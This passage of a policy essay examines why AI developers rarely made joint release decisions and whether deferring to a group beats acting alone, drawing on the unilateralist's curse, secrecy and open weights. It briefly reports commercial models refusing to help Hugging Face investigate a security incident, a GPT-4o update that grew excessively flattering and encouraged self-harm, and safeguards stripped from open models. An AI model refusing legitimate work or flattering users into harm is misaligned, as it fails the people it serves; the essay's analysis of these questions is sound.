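Groups also struggle to make joint decisions when their members disagree about the danger. This was a serious obstacle in 2019, when many researchers thought GPT-2 was harmless. The Partnership on AI later found no agreement on which research was risky, and two NeurIPS committees reading the same papers rarely flagged the same ones.

By 2026, governments' own tests and the flaws Claude Mythos Preview had found provided much stronger evidence. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who believed that AI's power was dangerously outpacing human control. People at two competing companies shared a worry about unreleased models, but no joint body was responsible for deciding what to do about them.

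Test results show what a model can do, but people can still disagree about how much harm its release will cause. Better evidence seems to have made individual developers more cautious, and it prompted the American government to act. It did not lead companies to make joint decisions about particular releases, so a lack of evidence explains the absence of such decisions better in 2019 than in 2026.

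### From a custom of openness to commercial secrecy

Machine learning researchers have long published their papers and code freely. This custom made withholding look selfish or unscientific, and it helps explain the hostility to OpenAI in 2019 and the emphasis on reproducibility at NeurIPS. But it was probably not the main obstacle to joint decisions, which did not become easier as leading companies grew more secretive, because each company decided alone what to keep secret, mainly for commercial reasons.

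Seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its competitive edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others entirely. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that these included work showing weaknesses in Google's models and in OpenAI's.

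Nicholas Carlini, first author of the 2024 paper on extracting part of a commercial model, had left DeepMind a month before that report. In *Career Update* (2025), Carlini wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that publishing had meant pushing papers through "regardless of what the rules say". This is one person's account, but it concerns security research, which other companies need to fix their own models. Carlini next joined Anthropic, and understood that it published its safety research but kept its methods for building better models private.

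A six-month embargo is about as long as the delay that Shevlane credits to staged release. But a company protecting its lead holds back whatever would help competitors, whether or not it is dangerous, and doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree that the work is risky. It may also publish a hazardous method that has no commercial value.

Two studies suggest that secrecy has spread well beyond DeepMind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at DeepMind. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of experimental papers at five conferences with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. This second decline therefore began years before the reports about DeepMind.

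Start-ups publish even less. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study of 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint. The study excluded blog posts and technical reports, which many of these companies prefer. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says in the article that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the design behind modern language models after publishing it in 2017, but another researcher says nobody paid Google for it.

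Developers also reveal less about the models they do release. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in which companies were scored, but most companies scored in both years did worse, including Meta, which dropped by 29 points, and OpenAI, which dropped by 14.

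A developer can release a model's weights to everyone and still conceal other information, including what a competitor would need to build the next model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all scored on openly released models, averaged only 30.

Secrecy can weaken the unilateralist's curse by reducing the number of actors who could release a similar model, but it also makes that number harder to estimate, so developers have less idea how cautious to be.

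Commercial secrets also hinder outside review. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over reviewers' publications until at least 5 October, although both had recently promised reviewers independence. Anthropic replied that its established reviewers choose what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential details but does not approve whole reports, and that reviewers can disclose large cuts.

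One proposal was to bar reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. This would make it harder for secrets to reach a competitor, but it would also exclude the people best placed to compare competitors' models, and a group deciding on releases would need those comparisons.

### Competition law

Antitrust law discourages competitors from agreeing to hold back products, so it could explain why the Forum's members exchange warnings but do not vote on releases. It explains little about the students of 2019, the NeurIPS reviewers or the proposed Stanford board, which would have left the final decision on release to each developer.

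The effect of antitrust law is uncertain even among the large companies. The Forum's director has asked for clearer guidance on sharing information, so the legal worry is real. But there is no public record of companies agreeing on a joint release rule and then abandoning it on legal advice. A company that doesn't want such a rule can also cite the law as a respectable reason to refuse.

### Which explanations carry most weight

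The norms rarely produced joint decisions mainly because nobody had the authority to enforce them and release brought private rewards. In machine learning, people followed a common line mainly when somebody could compel them or when they gave up little by doing so. Anthropic withdrew its models under a government order. Leahy decided not to release a replica that hardly worked, the Grover team accepted a short delay, and someone who finds a flaw loses little by waiting 90 days to disclose it. Companies also share information about attacks, though no authority compels them to, because nearly all of them benefit.

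The biologists of 1974 are a partial exception, since they gave up experiments they wanted to do even though no one had ordered them to. But they were a small community and had no competing products to launch. Their example suggests that authority matters most when people have a lot to lose by holding back.

Outsiders, the developers who don't join an agreement, are the next most important factor. They limit what any agreement can achieve and give its members an excuse to leave, but their presence doesn't explain why the leading companies didn't agree among themselves when they were months ahead of the outsiders. The custom of openness and disagreement about harm mattered most in the early cases. The explanation that the designers had modest aims fits many of the norms, but those aims may reflect what companies would accept.

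Commercial rivalry and the fear of antitrust suits discourage the same agreements among the leading developers, and both have been present since the Forum began, so the evidence cannot show how much each one matters. Clear guidance from regulators would help. If the companies learned that they could lawfully bind themselves to a common safety standard and still declined, the law would seem much less important than the revenue they stood to lose.

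## Whether deferring to the group would have been better

Joint decisions were rare, but that was a loss only if groups would have decided better than the developers who acted alone. Some critics doubt that groups generally decide better, and supporters of open models have further reasons to doubt it for AI.

### Progress by people who defied their peers

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to their principle of conformity. They write that if one "backtests" it on history, it is not clear that following it would have done good, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now recognise as progress. In the 2013 working paper, they admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this embarrassing, and left Galileo out of the 2016 version.

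*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, takes the objection further. It praises Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. According to the essay, people already conform too much, out of loyalty or fear of punishment, and a principle of deference would slow progress even more. It argues that where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

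Some of these examples do not fit the argument they are meant to refute. The model assumes that everyone wants the common good. Slaveholders and Nazis did not, so Tubman and Schindler had no reason to defer to them. Semmelweis is a better example, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing and stop if it did harm.

The 2016 paper contains a counterexample to the claim about weapons. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They believed secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Four governments are thought to have known the mechanism already, and each had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication was a mistake, but they are clearer that Thomas Austin made one when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia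 in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies to the historical objection. People may remember successful dissent better than failed dissent, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Many gambles on science could amount to one large bet that happened to succeed, which would be no reason to keep betting. Finally, people in the past may have deferred to authority so much that the curse helpfully offset this. In that case, removing the curse without also reducing the deference would make matters worse.

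To show how much this last reply matters, the table uses the model to compare five actors deciding alone with the same five obeying a majority vote. The release is worth −1 if harmful and +1 if good, and the actors' estimates of that value are either accurate on average or all shifted by 1.5 in the same direction.

| Shared bias | Harmful release happens: alone / vote | Good release happens: alone / vote |
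|---|---|---|
| None | 58% / 3% | over 99.9% / 97% |
| Too pessimistic | 3% / under 0.1% | 84% / 17% |
| Too optimistic | 99.7% / 83% | over 99.9% / over 99.9% |

Letting people act alone is much better than holding a vote when everyone is too pessimistic, as Galileo's opponents were. If everyone is too optimistic, a vote helps only a little, because the voters share the mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues suspect that science has lost most of its old bias against independence, since researchers now win prizes for being first. In machine learning, the custom of openness and the revenue from new products have also encouraged independent action. But companies also suppress research for commercial reasons. The case for deferring to the group is therefore stronger when deciding whether to release a dangerous model than when deciding whether to publish research that a company would rather hide.

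### Whistleblowers, cartels and vetoes

The 2013 paper also considers whether conformity would strengthen groups that are already powerful. In its example, mafia bosses have formed a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. An agreement among AI companies to withhold models could protect the public, the companies' profits, or both.

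Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam, raises a related difficulty. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so he would have stayed silent if he had deferred to an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the group can include people who were unable to act, and that many outsiders might have voted for publication. On this view, Ellsberg could have deferred to a group and still leaked the papers, but a determined dissenter could also look for a group that agrees with them.

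Whistleblowing is easier to treat separately in AI. An employee who reveals that a company ignored a test showing its model was dangerous has not given anyone the model. A norm of deference could cover the release of weights and detailed attack methods without covering reports of misconduct.

Giving every member a veto would create the opposite error, because one member could block a release that all the others supported. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays there. A veto would be especially risky among competing AI companies, since each could block a rival's product and claim to be acting out of caution. A majority vote would make this harder, but several companies could still combine against a competitor.

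Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University accepts the argument for the unilateralist's curse but thinks the curse matters less often than the model suggests. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass the drug on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. He thinks institutions often make good use of individual errors.

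Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no institution is ready to catch a mistake. He says future AI, but not the AI of 2016, falls into all three categories. By this reasoning, a developer has less need to defer to the group when releasing a hosted model that it can withdraw than when releasing open weights with the same abilities.

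### How people behave when one person is enough

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people allow for the curse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone in a group had the same goal but different information, and any one member could impose an outcome on the whole group.

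People often imposed an outcome that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back when acting seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. This happened less when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

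In one of the games, people adjusted little to the size of the group. Baldava describes the rules in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member gets a private hint that is 51% to 100% reliable, and decides in advance how reliable a hint pointing to B must be for them to insist on B.

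The table gives the thresholds from formulas that Baldava fitted to the experiment's data, for a prize of one cent.

| People in the group | Threshold people used | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 76% | 83% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% |
| 50 | 77% | 97% |

A one-dollar prize raised people's thresholds by about four points, which made groups of three slightly too cautious but still left groups of ten too bold. If all ten members use a threshold of 76%, they wrongly open B about 46% of the time when the prize is in A. Raising the threshold to 90% reduces this to about 10%, but when the prize is in B, they miss it about 10% of the time, up from less than 1%.

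Experiments that use small prizes or imagined scenarios cannot show how a company would treat a release worth billions of dollars. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites evidence that firms bidding in American federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But a firm that overpays at auction sees the loss in its own accounts, whereas a developer may never learn how other people used its model.

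Groups are also not necessarily more careful than individuals. *Risk-taking in social settings* (Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton, 2013) reports an experiment in which groups deciding together took more risk than isolated individuals. When people consulted one another but decided separately, they took no less risk on average, but their choices became more alike. Discussion before a vote could therefore reduce the independence that makes voting accurate.

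### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Whether a release is harmful depends partly on whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to compare how much a publication helps each side. Attackers gain little from a method they would have discovered anyway, or cannot understand or apply. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the work but not to produce it. Publishing code or weights extends this zone to less skilled people.

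Defenders gain if publication alerts them to a danger they had missed, brings more people to work on it, and leads to a fix that is easy to distribute. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace each building's entire lock system.

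Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse often resembled the lock problem because it exploited ordinary social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People cannot easily stop relying on voices to recognise colleagues, and detecting fakes might require monitoring private calls. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so a publication that harms security could still be worthwhile.

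The models that caused the most concern in 2026 were good at finding software flaws, and in software security disclosure usually favours defenders. But a model that finds thousands of flaws at once can overwhelm the people who repair them, as happened to Anthropic's partners that year. Publishing such a model helps defenders most if they have had time to use it first and can distribute repairs quickly.

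Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This question is useful for designing a common norm, because nobody would wait if everyone used the excuse. It is less useful to a developer who knows that a rival will publish equivalent weights next week regardless, because waiting alone would protect almost nobody.

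### What openness has brought so far

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and study a model's internal workings. People can also adapt a model to a neglected language or run it without sending private data to a company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier. Closed developers benefit too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that they often adopt techniques first developed in open models.

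Another argument for openness is that it prevents a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest case for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. If only a few companies can run the best models, they decide who may use them and for what. An agreement among those companies to withhold open models would increase their power, even if it also prevented harm.

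Security teams sometimes need a model without a company's restrictions. *開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post in Chinese, relays a report that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a security incident because they could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. Hugging Face reportedly used an open model from Z.AI instead. The source is weak, but the problem is plausible because investigating an attack and carrying one out can require the same commands. The post also describes a joint letter from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others opposing broad limits on open weights, and points out that hardware and cloud companies earn money when people run these models.

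The best-documented harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have also removed the safeguards from thousands of open text models, but that number doesn't measure how often the altered models are used for crimes, and many users may want them for harmless purposes.

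Casper and colleagues illustrate irreversibility with two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same for the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Safeguards built into open-weight models are still weak. Tse and colleagues report that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. A skilled team can remove a large model's safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't do it themselves. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better in some studies, especially in biology, but it was ineffective in one test on gpt-oss.

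None of this measures the balance of harm and benefit. Nobody can reliably track how people use downloaded models, and estimates of benefits are no firmer than estimates of harm. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. But that report limits the statement to models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and developers would most need to defer over models that are capable enough.

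### Three electorates, three answers

Even people who accept the principle of conformity must decide whose judgement counts. Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in hospital software, and could publish its weights now, in six months or never. The three groups below might each choose a different option, for invented but plausible reasons.

| Who votes | Likely choice | Reason | Weakness of the vote |
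|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Never | They have seen similar abilities in their own models | Many would lose sales to a free rival |
| Machine learning researchers | Now | They need weights to study and improve models | They gain from access and bear little of the harm |
| Hospitals and patients | In six months | They want the tool, but only after urgent repairs | Few can judge the technical evidence |

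Bostrom and colleagues also mention giving a vote to everyone competent to judge. Alternatively, specialists could estimate how likely an attack is and how long repairs would take, while representatives of the people affected decide how much risk the benefits justify. Specialists know more about the facts but have no special authority over how to weigh a patient's safety against cheaper software.

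The people affected by a release also differ. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a release is acceptable depends partly on a society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. A country with well-maintained hospital networks might reasonably want a model that would endanger a country without them, yet published weights are available in both. Governments could vote on their people's behalf, but their positions are not always settled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and security and control in a July speech, and that China had not decided how to balance them.

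Adding voters does not correct a bias they share. If voters are as over-optimistic as the five in the earlier example, even a vote of 101 will almost always approve a harmful release. A reader of the LessWrong essay similarly warns about a majority that takes its opinions from a single guru. Its many votes contain little more information than one. The reader advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that they should form an independent opinion but rely on many opinions for important actions.

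### When deference improves the outcome

Deference is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it delays or blocks. If a harmful release does as much harm as a good one does good, a majority vote among five unbiased actors is better than letting each decide alone, as long as more than about 5% of the disputed releases are harmful. If a good release does ten times as much good as a harmful one does harm, more than about 36% must be harmful for the vote to be better. The historical objection is therefore serious, because a few dissenters may have done enough good to outweigh many failures.

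The case for deferring to the group is usually stronger when a model's weights would be open, because the group can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. A six-month delay also loses only six months of benefits, unless the developer runs out of money or interest. Losing those months can still be serious if the model would help defenders against an attack already under way.

GPT-2's own dangers turned out to be small, so they gave little reason to defer to the group. A vote would be more useful for an open model with strong hacking ability, provided that the likely publishers obeyed it and defenders used the delay to fix vulnerabilities. If one determined publisher ignored the vote, the others would give up the benefits of their own releases and prevent little harm. Deferring would do harm if the voters wanted to hide their own mistakes or protect their sales, because the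 person willing to act alone might then be the only one considering the public interest.
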